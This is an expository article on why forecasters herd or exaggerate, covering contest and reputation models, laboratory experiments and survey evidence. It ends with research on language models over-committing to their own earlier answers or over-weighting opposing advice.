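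If the consensus is again 0, the signal is 2, and all the rivals report honestly, moving from the honest forecast of 1 to a forecast of 2 reduces the chance of being exactly right by 63%. But it reduces the number of rivals who would share the prize by 78%, because few of them will have forecast 2 even if that is the outcome. The best response to honest rivals is to report the raw signal. A small exaggeration helps because the chance of being right hardly changes near its peak, while the number of rivals sharing the prize falls immediately.

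If everyone exaggerates, unusual forecasts become more crowded and there is less to gain from them. In equilibrium, all the forecasters give their signals the weight

(√(τ² + 4ντ) − τ) / 2ν = (√5 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.62,

instead of the honest 0.50. A forecaster with a signal of 2 reports 1.24.

A reader who knows this weight can divide the forecast by it to recover the signal, despite the exaggeration. Even a reader who takes the contest forecasts literally gets an expected squared error of 0.53, compared with 0.68 from forecasters who care only about reputation.

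### What tips the balance

Most forecasters probably want both a good reputation and the attention that comes from beating their rivals. Marinovic and colleagues combine the two aims, with θ measuring how much reputation matters relative to the contest. For a forecaster with a signal of 2, their formula gives:

| θ | Forecast | |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.24 | Anti-herding |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | Honest |
| 0.50 | 0.73 | Herding |
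| 0.75 | 0.41 | Herding |
| 1 or more | None of this form | Only coarse reports survive |

Forecasts are honest only when θ is exactly τν/[2(τ + ν)], which is 0.25 here. The values of θ mean little in practice because they depend on the units used to measure the two rewards. But forecasts in this model are honest only by coincidence, and a small change in either incentive makes them dishonest.

A different kind of reward can make honest forecasting the best strategy. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) contrasts a single prize with *proper scoring rules*, which reward each forecaster for their own accuracy so that nobody gains by misreporting. Reputation can work the same way if the evaluator commits to judging forecasters only by the distance between forecast and outcome. This commitment may be hard to keep, because an evaluator who wants to assess a forecaster's skill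 will learn more by working out what signal the forecaster received.

The effect of rivals depends on who is ahead. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) studies contests in which the highest total score wins. Suppose one forecaster knows whether an event has a 30% or a 70% chance, and the other knows only that these two probabilities are equally likely. The informed forecaster rounds to 0% or 100%. If the uninformed forecaster honestly says 50%, they win only when the less likely outcome occurs, which is 30% of the time. If they choose 0% or 100% at random, they win 40% of the time. The incentive to exaggerate grows with the number of rivals.

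Over many events, a forecaster who is far ahead has the opposite incentive. Suppose the leader knows whether each event has a 10% or a 90% chance, and the rivals always say 50%. An honest leader wins as long as fewer than 30% of the events turn out the unlikely way. If the leader moves its reports toward the rivals', to 30% and 70%, this limit rises to 40%. Monroe and colleagues compare this to a sports team slowing down the game to protect its lead. But the incentive can be very weak, because with 32 such events an honest leader would lose less than once in a thousand contests.

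According to Marinovic and colleagues, if the evaluator never learns the outcome, forecasters who care only about reputation and don't know their own ability would always report the consensus, because an unusual forecast could never be shown to be right. Forecasters who do know their ability have a reason to exaggerate, as Prendergast and Stole's managers do at the start of a project, because an unusual forecast can be a sign of ability.

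Herding also depends on how the evaluator acts on a good opinion of someone. In Hörner and Onuchic's *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026), a judge must choose between two speakers, as when a person compares two chatbots' answers during training. One speaker knows the truth, a number between −1 and 1, and the other knows nothing. The judge has only a rough idea of the truth. If that idea is accurate to within 0.5, the uninformed speaker will sound plausible half the time by claiming 0 but only a quarter of the time by claiming 1. If the judge picks at random when both speakers sound plausible, moderate claims have the advantage, as in Ottaviani and Sørensen's model.

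A judge can remove this advantage by favoring the more extreme of two plausible claims, and the expert can then tell the truth. Hörner and Onuchic show that this equilibrium gives the judge the best chance of picking the expert. However, the judge must independently know something about the answer, and real judges may not break ties this way.

### A laboratory test

These theories are hard to test with real forecasts because researchers can't see forecasters' private signals. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022) solved this problem by creating the signals themselves. They used balls with a colored core, which was the outcome, inside a colored shell, which was the signal. A computer was equally likely to use either of two urns. Every shell matched its core in the informative urn, while the shell's color was unrelated to the core's in the uninformative one.

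The reporter saw only the shell and reported it to the evaluator as blue or orange. The evaluator then saw the core and estimated the probability that the ball came from the informative urn. Reporters earned more when this estimate was higher, and evaluators earned more when it was accurate. Blue cores were always more common, so reporters had an incentive to call an orange shell blue. To keep the game simple, reporters with a blue shell had to say so. Before seeing the shell, reporters chose whether they would report an orange one truthfully.

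When 60% of the cores were blue, an orange shell meant a two-thirds chance of an orange core. Reporters facing a trusting evaluator should then have told the truth, although misreporting was also an equilibrium. When 80% of the cores were blue, an orange shell meant only a 43% chance of an orange core, and misreporting was the only equilibrium.

The main experiment had 94 participants, who played 64 rounds each. In the later rounds, reporters planned to misreport 51% of the time when 60% of the cores were blue and 63% of the time when 80% were. The difference is in the predicted direction but much smaller than if everyone had followed their incentives. Only 15% of reporters switched as the theory predicts, while about 41% usually misreported in both conditions and 30% were usually truthful in both, perhaps because they disliked lying.

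Evaluators should have paid less attention to whether a "blue" report was correct when 80% of the cores were blue, because reporters were misreporting more often. Instead they paid more attention to it:

| Estimated chance of an informative urn after a "blue" report | 60% blue cores | 80% blue cores |
|---|---|---|
| Report correct: evaluators' average | 54% | 56% |
| Report correct: best estimate | 57% | 55% |
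| Report wrong: evaluators' average | 35% | 30% |
| Report wrong: best estimate | 40% | 44% |

An evaluator who uses Bayes' rule and knows how often reporters misreported makes the best estimates. Meloso and colleagues found that people's estimates fit a model in which evaluators mistake accuracy for honesty. A reporter who always says "blue" will usually be right when most cores are blue, and evaluators seem to have given such reporters too much credit for honesty. They also punished wrong reports too harshly, which made misreporting less profitable than it would have been with better-informed evaluators, though still more profitable than honest reporting when 80% of the cores were blue.

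Meloso and colleagues then replaced the evaluators with computers that used Bayes' rule and treated every report as truthful. With 60% blue cores, when honesty paid better, truthful plans rose from 49% to about 66%. With 80% blue cores, they stayed at roughly a third. The incentives had a much clearer effect when reporters could count on being believed. When the computers instead started with uncertainty about whether reports were truthful and learned from experience, reporters behaved much as they had with human evaluators.

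## What professional forecasters do

Outside the laboratory, researchers have only the published forecasts and the eventual outcome to judge whether forecasters report what they believe. Most of the evidence comes from two tests, one that compares a forecast with the same person's previous forecast and one that compares it with the consensus.

### Two tests of a forecasting record

In the first test, researchers take each forecast error (the outcome minus the forecast) and regress it on the revision that produced the forecast:

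outcome − forecast = *a* + *b* × (forecast − previous forecast) + unexplained error.

The slope *b* is the *error-on-revision coefficient*. Forecasters know their own revisions, so if they use their information well, those revisions can't predict their errors, and the slope is zero. Suppose a forecaster raises a growth forecast from 2% to 3%, and *a* is zero. If the slope is −0.2, growth averages 2.8% in such cases, so the forecaster over-reacted. If it is +0.2, growth averages 3.2%, and the forecaster under-reacted, as someone who defends old forecasts would. Researchers have also run this regression on a language model's forecasts.

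Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati developed the second test, which I'll call the overshoot test, in *Who herds?* (2006). An honest forecast should be too high about as often as it is too low, whether it lies above or below the consensus. But if the consensus is 2% and a forecaster who expects 3% reports 2.5%, the outcome will be higher than the report more than half the time. The test averages the share of forecasts above the consensus that prove too high and the share of forecasts below it that prove too low. A result of one half is neutral, a lower one suggests herding, and a higher one suggests anti-herding. If 60 of 100 forecasts above the consensus prove too high and 50 of 100 below it prove too low, the result is 0.55.

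Averaging the two rates guards against surprises that affect every forecaster. After an unexpected boom, for example, only 40% of the forecasts above the consensus might prove too high, while 60% of those below it prove too low, but the average would still be one half.

The theories of herding and anti-herding predict different results on these tests. The table below gives the predictions for the earlier example, in which forecasters' independent signals are as precise as the consensus.

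| Forecasters' behavior | Weight on own signal | Error-on-revision coefficient, individuals | Error-on-revision coefficient, average forecast | Overshoot test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shade forecasts to impress a trusting evaluator | 0.25 | +1.00 | +3.00 | 0.35 |
| Report honestly | 0.50 | 0 | +1.00 | 0.50 |
| Compete for a single prize | 0.62 | −0.19 | +0.62 | 0.57 |

The average forecast moves too little in every row, even when everyone is honest. Each forecaster discounts their own signal because it contains errors, but these errors cancel out across many forecasters. If growth will be two points above the consensus, the signals will also average two points above it, while honest forecasts will average only one point above it. So an average that moves too little isn't evidence that any individual forecaster is stubborn.

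### Careers and bold forecasts

Some of the best evidence that reputation matters comes from the careers of stock analysts, who forecast companies' earnings. *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (Hong, Kubik and Solomon, 2000) found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts. They were also more likely to lose their jobs over bold forecasts (those far from the consensus), even when their accuracy was the same. Inexperienced analysts stayed closer to the consensus, as would be expected if they understood the risk.

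Employers also reward things other than skill. *Analyzing the Analysts* (Hong and Kubik, 2003) found that accurate analysts were more likely to move to prestigious firms, but that among equally accurate analysts, those who were more optimistic than the consensus were also more likely to do so. Optimism mattered more, and accuracy less, for analysts who covered shares that their own firm had helped to sell. These analysts had a reason to please their employer that had little to do with looking skilled.

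Owen Lamont found a similar link between age and boldness among economists. According to The University of Chicago Magazine, Lamont had spent two years at a forecasting firm and believed that forecasters "get paid for" their reputation. In *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters* (2000), which dates from 1995, Lamont analyzed two decades of year-end forecasts from *Business Week* and reports that forecasters made more radical forecasts as they became older and more established, and that their accuracy got significantly worse. The loss of accuracy makes it less likely that older forecasters departed from the consensus because they knew more, since their forecasts should then have been better.

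This pattern doesn't hold everywhere. *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997) repeated Lamont's test on a different group of US forecasters and got results that contradicted Lamont's. It attributes this to a difference in how the two surveys work. The Survey of Professional Forecasters publishes individual forecasts without names, as Broer and Kohlhas note in *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior*, which could matter because a striking forecast there can't bring its author publicity. Clement and Tse (2005) found in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting* that stock analysts' boldness increased with both experience and past accuracy, so some of that boldness may reflect ability.

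These studies look at how far forecasts are from the consensus, and most of them don't show whether forecasters cling to their own earlier views. However, in the 1998 version of the analyst study, Hong, Kubik and Solomon report that older analysts revised their forecasts less often. That fits Prendergast and Stole's prediction that people become rigid later on, although someone can revise rarely and still revise by the right amount. A gap between young and old forecasters also doesn't show which group is distorting its forecasts, because the young may be herding, the old may be exaggerating, or both.

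Ehrbeck and Waldmann (1996), in *Why Are Professional Forecasters Biased?*, tested a reputational theory more directly. In their models, clients watch a forecaster make several forecasts of the same thing and judge the forecaster before learning the outcome. This gives forecasters a reason to imitate the patterns typical of able colleagues, so their forecasts should be biased toward those patterns. If able forecasters usually make small revisions, for example, weaker ones should revise too little.

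Ehrbeck and Waldmann found that forecasts were biased in the directions typical of forecasters with large errors. Someone trying to appear able would have done better to bias forecasts in the opposite directions. Ehrbeck and Waldmann rejected their strategic models and concluded that the results fit psychological explanations. The finding is less of a problem for contest theory because that theory predicts larger errors.

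### Anti-herding or noise?

Researchers who use the overshoot test have mostly found anti-herding. Bernhardt and colleagues found it among financial analysts, and Naujoks, Aretz and colleagues (2008), in *Do German security analysts herd?*, found it in German earnings forecasts. Pierdzioch, Rülke and Stadtmann (2012), in *Housing Starts in Canada, Japan, and the United States*, applied the test to more than 20,000 forecasts of how many homes builders would start. The forecasts date from 1989 to 2009, or from 1991 in Japan. These are the results for the current year:

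| Country | Forecasts above the consensus that proved too high | Forecasts below the consensus that proved too low | Overshoot test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 52.3% | 64.7% | 0.58 |
| Japan | 55.9% | 73.9% | 0.65 |
| United States | 50.0% | 70.1% | 0.60 |

All three results are significantly above one half. The results for the following year are a little lower, from 0.55 in Canada to 0.63 in Japan, but also significant. Pierdzioch and colleagues also found strong anti-herding when they used the previous month's consensus, which matters because forecasters might not know the current consensus when they submit their numbers.

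Forecasters with higher scores on the overshoot test were also less accurate in Canada and the United States. By the study's estimates for current-year forecasts, a Canadian forecaster who scored 0.7 would have typical errors about 19% larger than one who scored 0.5. In the United States the difference would be about 12%, and the evidence for it is weaker. The relationship was not significant in Japan, where anti-herding was strongest. Pierdzioch and colleagues suggest that exaggeration can still be profitable if some customers buy only occasionally and choose whoever was right last time.

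A simpler explanation, though, is that forecasters have no private information and don't care about standing out, but each misjudges the outlook a little differently every quarter. If outcomes vary around the consensus with a standard deviation of one point and forecasts vary around it with a standard deviation of half a point, a forecast above the consensus will prove too high about 65% of the time. The overshoot test would then give 0.65, the same as in Japan, and the forecasters with the largest misjudgments would have the highest scores and the worst accuracy.

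Clements (2018), in *Do Macro-Forecasters Herd?*, shows how such noise affects several tests. In a regression version of the overshoot test, noise gives forecast errors a negative slope on the forecaster's distance from an earlier consensus, even when forecasters don't behave strategically. The size of that slope is then the share of the variance in this distance that comes from noise. If noise accounts for a fifth of the variance, the slope is −0.2, which a researcher could easily mistake for evidence of anti-herding.

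The same noise looks like herding in a test based on revisions. A forecaster who was too high last quarter because of a passing misjudgment will usually move back toward the consensus this quarter, even without paying any attention to it. Clements tested about 150 forecasters individually in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters for 1981 to 2013 and found signs of both herding and anti-herding. For inflation, the revision test indicated herding for about 60% of them, while the regression version of the overshoot test indicated anti-herding for about half. Herding and anti-herding can't both have been these forecasters' main behavior. Another test, which this kind of noise doesn't distort, found a significant effect for relatively few.

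The choice of test may also explain why findings shifted from herding to anti-herding, without any change in how forecasters behave. Clements lists 20 studies of economic and business forecasters. Six of the seven published by 2003 reported some form of herding, while eight of the twelve published since 2010 reported anti-herding. Bernhardt and colleagues published the overshoot test between these two periods, and many later researchers adopted it.

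Different methods still produce different answers for stock analysts. *Do Analysts Herd?* (Jegadeesh and Kim, 2007) found that share prices moved more when an analyst's new buy or sell recommendation moved away from the consensus than when it moved closer. This makes sense if investors believe that analysts like to follow each other and need a strong reason not to. *Do financial analysts herd* uses the number of analysts who cover a company. In its theory, forecasts become less spread out as more analysts join if analysts want to match each other, and more spread out if they want to differ. Its evidence from US earnings forecasts points to an incentive to herd.

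The newest large study, Allayioti and Garratt's *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, used forecasts of nine currencies against the US dollar up to December 2024, in some cases starting in the mid-1990s. Each currency usually had about 40 forecasters, who looked between one month and a year ahead. A revision test indicated herding in 86% of cases when it used the current consensus, but in only 44% when it used an earlier one that forecasters could already have seen. Clements had warned that a test can falsely indicate herding if it assumes forecasters know the current consensus.

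A test based on forecast errors found neither herding nor anti-herding in 51% of cases. In the rest, it found anti-herding more often than herding. Allayioti and Garratt attribute most of the differences between forecasters to differing views and noise. Their accuracy figures support this. At horizons of up to six months, for every currency, more than 90% of forecasters had larger errors than a forecast of no change. If forecasters know so little about where a currency is going, their disagreements probably don't reflect much private information.

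Theories of herding also suggest that people follow each other more when they are uncertain. Allayioti and Garratt added measures of market volatility, policy uncertainty and geopolitical risk to their tests, but these made little difference to the results.

### Individuals revise too much, averages too little

A forecaster who stands by old forecasts in order to look consistent should have a positive error-on-revision coefficient. Broer and Kohlhas, whose article appeared in 2024, estimated it for forecasts of US inflation a year ahead, using the Survey of Professional Forecasters from 1970 to 2020:

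| | Coefficient | Standard error | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual forecasts | −0.199 | 0.067 | 5,480 |
| Average forecast | +1.118 | 0.287 | 196 |

On average, when an individual forecaster raised a forecast by one point, inflation turned out about 0.2 points lower than the new forecast. But when the average forecast rose by half a point, inflation turned out almost 0.6 points higher than the new average. These results are compatible, as the contest row in the first table shows, because individuals can put too much weight on their own information while the average forecast still lags behind their combined information.

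As a group, these forecasters revise too much rather than persisting with their earlier forecasts. The effect is modest, and revisions account for only about 2% of the variation in individual errors. It also varies by period and region. For US economic growth, the coefficient was −0.19 over the whole period but only −0.09 after 1992, too small to distinguish from zero. For growth in the euro area it was +0.41, which means under-reaction, though Broer and Kohlhas put little weight on this because the data start only in 2000. Allayioti and Garratt found mostly over-reaction in exchange rate forecasts, more clearly at longer horizons. In their pooled regressions, the coefficient was significant for one of the nine currencies at one month, five at three months and all nine at six months.

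Individual forecasters revise too much, which rules out several explanations. Herding would make them revise too little, and if they were rational but couldn't pay attention to everything, their revisions wouldn't predict their errors at all. Over-revision is consistent with contest theory and with the theory that less informed forecasters over-react to their own information to imitate better-informed ones.

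To separate the remaining theories, Broer and Kohlhas looked at how forecasters use public information. In both strategic theories, forecasters exaggerate their private information but use public information efficiently, so public information should not predict their errors. The same holds if forecasters are simply overconfident in their private information. In another theory, *diagnostic expectations*, people exaggerate whatever is new, so they should over-react to public news too.

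The results fit none of these theories. Forecasters over-reacted to some public information, including recent inflation and the previous quarter's consensus. When that consensus was one point higher, inflation was about 0.19 points lower relative to individual forecasts. But forecasters under-reacted to other information, such as changes in the exchange rate and the unemployment rate. Broer and Kohlhas put the probability of getting all their estimates by chance at less than one in a thousand.

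One proposal is that forecasters are overconfident in two ways. They think their private information is more precise than it is, which makes them revise too much, and they also think it is better than other people's. The second belief leads them to give a consensus too little credit, because they think the people behind it are poorly informed. But it also leads them to read too much into any change in the consensus, because they think those people respond only weakly to news. Suppose every forecaster puts a weight of one half on their own signal but believes that others put a weight of only a quarter on theirs. If the consensus rises by half a point, the signals behind it have risen by one point on average, but each forecaster will infer that they have risen by two.

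Which effect is stronger depends on the public information. Broer and Kohlhas's model predicts over-reaction to precise signals and under-reaction to vague ones, and the survey data show roughly this pattern. There is also some direct evidence of overconfidence. Inflation fell within forecasters' 95% ranges only 85% of the time by one method and 72% by another. There is less evidence that people think their information is better than other people's. It comes mainly from a survey of company managers in New Zealand, whose answers imply that they considered their own inflation expectations about 45% more accurate than those of others.

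The model reproduces the size of the over-revision, but this is a weak test because Broer and Kohlhas chose its parameters to match that size. The model also requires forecasters to be very overconfident, believing that the typical error in their private information is less than half its true size.

### Reputation, overconfidence or noise

This dispute is hard to settle with published forecasts because different motives can produce the same numbers. In the contest example, a forecaster who wants to beat rivals puts a weight of 0.62 on their own signal. So does a forecaster with no rivals who believes the signal is 1.62 times as precise as it is. Both have an error-on-revision coefficient of −0.19 and an overshoot result of 0.57. Honest forecasts with random error added can produce the same coefficient if that error accounts for about a fifth of the variance of revisions.

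The evidence on public information favors overconfidence, but only over simple versions of the rival theories. Broer and Kohlhas accept that a combination of theories might also fit. Their results come mostly from a survey that doesn't publish forecasters' names, so forecasters have less to gain from looking skilled than they do in a magazine that names them. But they also found almost the same over-revision among forecasters at financial firms and at other firms (−0.38 in both cases). If financial-industry incentives were responsible, one would expect a difference.

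Clements also uses "noise" broadly, for anything that makes forecasts less accurate without reflecting private information. This includes putting the wrong weight on one's own information, so overconfidence would count as noise. It also includes different economic models, different views about the long run, and a greater fear of erring on one side than on the other. Purely random errors can't be the full explanation, because Broer and Kohlhas show that they wouldn't produce the mixture of over- and under-reaction to public information.

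Lasting differences of opinion probably explain a good deal of the disagreement among forecasters. In *Heterogeneous Expectations among Professional Forecasters*, a survey of the research, Conrad and Lahiri (2024) conclude that forecasters disagree mainly because they have different ideas about how the economy works and how reliable new information is. Some are more optimistic than their colleagues year after year. They needn't be trying to stand out, though a forecaster who has built a reputation as an optimist might behave in much the same way.

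Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *Learning About the Long Run*, argue that forecasters can make predictable errors even while learning rationally about slow changes in the economy. If inflation settles at a higher level than anyone has seen before, careful forecasters may need years to be sure that the change will last, and until then their forecasts will repeatedly be too low. A researcher looking back over the whole period can see a pattern that nobody could have used at the time.

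The career evidence is the strongest reason to think that reputation affects forecasts, because it shows that employers punish boldness as well as error. But it shows pressure on young analysts to stay near the consensus, while most tests of the forecasts themselves point to exaggeration or noise. A study that compared the same people's named and anonymous forecasts could help separate the explanations. Overconfidence and honest mistakes should affect both sets of forecasts, while concern for reputation should matter much more when clients can see who made them.

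## When models hold on to their own earlier answers

A language model may repeat a wrong answer because it lacks the fact it needs, rather than because it is holding on to the answer. In that case, it will probably repeat the mistake even when it can't see what it said before. In *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026), Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, answered questions both immediately and with full step-by-step reasoning, and the reasoning often ended in the same wrong answer. The model was also poor at judging its own answers. When its answer from partway through the reasoning was right and its final answer was wrong, it picked the right one 7% of the time on one set of questions and never on another.

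To show that a model holds on to its earlier answer, an experimenter has to keep the model, the question and the new evidence the same, and change only whether the model can see that answer. Any difference in the model's response is then due to seeing the earlier answer. But the difference could arise because the model changes its answer too often when the earlier one is hidden, so the experimenter also needs to know how much the new evidence should have changed the model's confidence.

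Falk and Zimmermann's peas experiment needed a separate group of people for each of its two conditions, but a single model can answer under both. Researchers can also measure the model's confidence without leaving it any memory of the measurement.

### Showing and hiding the first answer

Kumaran and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, ran this experiment on several models in 2025, focusing on Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters. It answered 2,000 latitude questions like the one about Ban Pa Sak. The wrong option was always 50% above or below the right one, which made the questions hard enough that the model got about three quarters of them right.

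The researchers calculated the model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the two options, after using other questions to rescale those probabilities to match how often the model was right. In the second turn, the model's first answer was either visible or hidden. The invented adviser agreed, disagreed or had its answer hidden, and its stated accuracy ranged from 50% to 100% in steps of ten points. The researchers tested every question in all 36 combinations of these conditions.

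| Share of answers that the model changed | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser disagrees | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| No advice | about 12% | 0% |
| Adviser agrees | almost 0% | 0% |
| All trials | 32.5% | 13.1% |

The clearest evidence is in the row without advice, where the 12% is derived from the other figures. The model changed about one in eight answers when its first answer was hidden, because its answers are partly random and the second prompt is worded differently, but it changed none when the first answer was visible. Showing the model its first answer also raised its confidence in that answer by about 0.21, although this added no new information about the city. Psychologists call this *choice-supportive bias*, greater confidence in an option because one chose it earlier.

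The model still responded to the advice when its first answer was visible. It changed its answer more often when the adviser was more accurate and when its own initial confidence was lower, as a careful reasoner would.

The model might keep its earlier answer simply because it copies the answer it sees. Kumaran and colleagues tested this with a task the model always got right, picking the even number out of two. In some trials they replaced its answer with the wrong one. The model changed 74.5% of these planted answers, compared with 8.8% of its own correct ones, so it must still have been reading the question. But these mistakes were easy to catch, and the model left about a quarter of them in place, so copying could still play some part when the model is unsure.

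Another possibility is that text in the prompt outweighs what the model learned in training. To test this, the researchers invented 400 cities with meaningless four-letter names and listed their latitudes in the prompt. The bias remained even though the answer and the facts were then both in the prompt. The model changed 33.2% of its hidden answers but only 17.2% of its visible ones.

Three other models also changed visible answers less often than hidden ones. The difference was 17 percentage points for the larger Gemma 3 27B, 15 for GPT-4o and 25 for o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. GPT-4o and o1-preview got harder questions, in which the two latitudes were closer together. A small DeepSeek model didn't follow the advice at all, so it was unsuitable for the comparison.

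Seeing its earlier answer made GPT-4o much less likely to change it when there was no advice, but only slightly less likely when an adviser disagreed. Without advice, GPT-4o changed 35.2% of hidden answers and 0.7% of visible ones. With opposing advice, it changed 87.9% of hidden answers and 83.8% of visible ones.

The bias also appears outside questions about latitude. Zhuang, Cao and colleagues, in *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (2025), tested 19 models on tasks adapted from studies of people. They report that models may evaluate options, or attribute features to them, in ways that support their initial choices. Kumaran, in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), concludes that the confidence models state in words tracks their commitment to an answer more than whether the answer is correct.

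### Too much weight on opposing advice

Kumaran and colleagues also found that models can give too much weight to advice that opposes their earlier answers. When Gemma 3 12B couldn't see its first answer, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule warrants, while supporting advice moved it only 1.10 times as far. The larger Gemma model and GPT-4o had the same imbalance. The ratios for opposing and supporting advice were 3.40 and 1.26 for the larger Gemma model, and 2.44 and 1.08 for GPT-4o. This isn't *confirmation bias*, in which people give too much weight to evidence that supports their view.

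When there are two options, an adviser with a stated accuracy of 50% is no better than a coin toss, so its opinion should change nothing. Yet when such an adviser disagreed and the first answer was hidden, the 12B model switched more than half the time if its initial confidence was below about 0.77. For an adviser with 70% accuracy, this threshold was 0.96, although a Bayesian would switch only if their confidence were below 0.70.

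The two biases can act on the same question. In the earlier example, the 70% adviser's disagreement should lower the model's confidence in A from 0.80 to 0.63. If the model can't see its earlier answer, its confidence falls 2.58 times as far as it should, to 0.37, and it switches to B. If it can see the answer, Kumaran and colleagues estimate that the advice has about 2.0 times the effect it should, which lowers confidence by 0.34. But seeing the answer also raises confidence by 0.21, so the model ends at 0.67 and stays with A.

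| Confidence in A, starting from 0.80 | Bayes' rule | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser says B | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| No advice | 0.80 | 0.80 | close to 1 |
| Adviser says A | 0.90 | 0.91 | close to 1 |

These figures apply the 12B model's average biases to a single question, although the real effects varied with its starting confidence. Still, they show why the same model can seem stubborn in one conversation and easily swayed in another. With its earlier answer visible, the model's two biases nearly cancel out when the adviser disagrees, but when nobody disagrees, only the choice-supportive bias remains and the model becomes much too confident.

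Kumaran and colleagues' comparison with an ideal Bayesian shows the same thing across all the questions. In the next table, a positive number means the model ended up too confident in its first answer, and a negative number means it wasn't confident enough.

| Average excess confidence | No advice, hidden | No advice, visible | Opposing advice, hidden | Opposing advice, visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
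| Gemma 3 12B | 0.00 | +0.21 | −0.30 | +0.09 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −0.08 | +0.14 | −0.34 | +0.01 |
| GPT-4o | −0.15 | +0.14 | −0.31 | −0.25 |

Most of the gap between the 85.0% and 39.2% switching rates in the first table comes from excessive switching when the answer is hidden, so the gap does not show that the higher rate is sensible and the lower one stubborn. When opposing advice arrived and the answer was visible, the smaller Gemma model held to its answer slightly too strongly, the larger one was about right on average, and GPT-4o still gave way too easily. The larger model may have handled individual questions badly, because large errors in both directions can average out to near zero.

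Kumaran and colleagues then built a statistical model of these effects using factual questions with four options. It also predicted Gemma 3 12B's confidence and changes of mind on school mathematics problems fairly well. In a 2026 version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, they describe the pattern as a competition between the two biases. They had earlier suggested that approval training might cause the over-reaction to opposing advice, but didn't test this.

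### When the answer belongs to someone else

In another experiment, Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma 3 12B that the first answer came from another language model of similar size. The bias disappeared, and the model changed 31.3% of the answers when they were hidden and 33.2% when they were visible. They concluded that the model has an irrational tendency to stick with an answer when that answer is its own.

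However, the prompt that attributed the answer to another model also included a warning that the other model's accuracy was unknown. The original prompt had no such warning about Gemma's own answer, so some of the difference could come from the warning.

*Labels, Sources and Routes* describes a cleaner comparison, in which only the label on a fixed answer changed. Models rated an answer's reliability about 0.10 points higher on a seven-point scale when it was labeled as their own. In the part of the experiment that tested correction, they still fixed every wrong answer under both labels. The label might matter more where mistakes are harder to spot.

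Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, found much larger effects for moral dilemmas, which have no agreed right answer. They asked eight models for a judgment on a scale from 1 to 7, for example on whether it is acceptable to break a promise in order to prevent serious harm. They then presented the dilemma again, along with a position that the model hadn't favored, and described this as the earlier answer of the model itself, the user or another AI. They counted the model as adopting the position if it now gave it a higher probability than its original favorite. The three older models in the table adopted it most often when they believed it was their own:

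| Share of planted positions adopted | Labeled as the model's own | Labeled as the user's | Labeled as another AI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 44% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 61% | 49% |
| Qwen-2.5 (7B) | 100% | 100% | 61% |

The effect was much weaker in the newest models. When the prompt described the position as the model's previous answer, GPT-5.4 adopted it in 12% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 19% and Qwen-3.7-Max in 42%. All of them still adopted a position more often when it was labeled as their own than as another AI's, but the gap was only 5 percentage points for GPT-5.4, compared with 74 for GPT-4o. Results from 2024 and 2025 may therefore overstate how strongly current models hold on to their answers. Because the newer models are mostly also more capable, the comparison doesn't show whether the difference comes from their age or their capability.

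Most of the effect came from the word "your". On a smaller set of dilemmas, GPT-4o adopted 81% of the positions introduced with "Note that your previous answer was", but 13% when "your" was removed. For Qwen-3.7-Max, "your" was enough even without "Note that".

Wang and Koch then argued against the positions each model had adopted and in favor of its original view. Seven of the eight models kept between 26% and 47% of their adopted positions, and Qwen-2.5 kept 86%. GPT-5.4 kept 27%, about the same as GPT-4o. But GPT-5.4 had adopted far fewer positions, so it would have both adopted and kept only about 3% of those planted as its own, compared with almost a quarter for GPT-4o.

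Once GPT-4o adopted a position, it was equally likely to keep it whether the prompt had attributed the position to GPT-4o, the user or another AI. Wang and Koch infer that ownership affects which positions a model adopts but not which ones it keeps. However, GPT-4o accepts almost any position labeled as its own, whereas it probably already favored the ones it accepts from another AI. Positions it already favored should be easier to keep, and this could hide an effect of ownership on which positions it keeps.

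Labeling an argument as the model's own can also make the model give up its answer. *Who Flips?* (2026) tests models with arguments against their answers, presented either anonymously or as the model's own earlier reasoning. All seven models switched more often when the argument was presented as their own, by 7.1 percentage points on average, though the increase was under one point for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-26B. Models seem to give more weight to whatever the prompt says they produced, even when it contradicts the answer they have just given.

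Hiding who said what may remove this credit. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) reports that Choi and colleagues removed identity markers from debates between models. One model's gap between conformity to others and obstinacy about its own answers fell from 0.608 to 0.024.

### When one answer affects a different question

An earlier answer can also influence what a model says about something else. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) studied this kind of *self-commitment*, the shift in a model's later answers caused by one of its own earlier answers. The study covered 22 models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, ranging from 0.5 to 73 billion parameters. All were open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters.

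Armstrong wrote six yes/no questions for each of 120 activities, foods, animals and social groups. Chess, for example, came with the questions of whether it is a sport, whether it is dangerous and whether it is mainly a hobby. Each conversation contained two different questions about the same thing. Armstrong inserted either "Yes" or "No" as the model's answer to the first and measured how this changed its answer to the second. The two versions of a conversation differed in just that one word, so nothing else could have caused the change. The measure is

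log-odds of "Yes" to question 2 after "Yes" − log-odds of "Yes" to question 2 after "No",

where the log-odds are the logarithm of the probability of "Yes" divided by the probability of "No". Suppose the model says that chess is mainly a hobby with a probability of 60% after "Yes, it's a sport" and 70% after "No, it isn't". The measure is then −0.44, and the negative sign means that the first answer pushed the second the opposite way.

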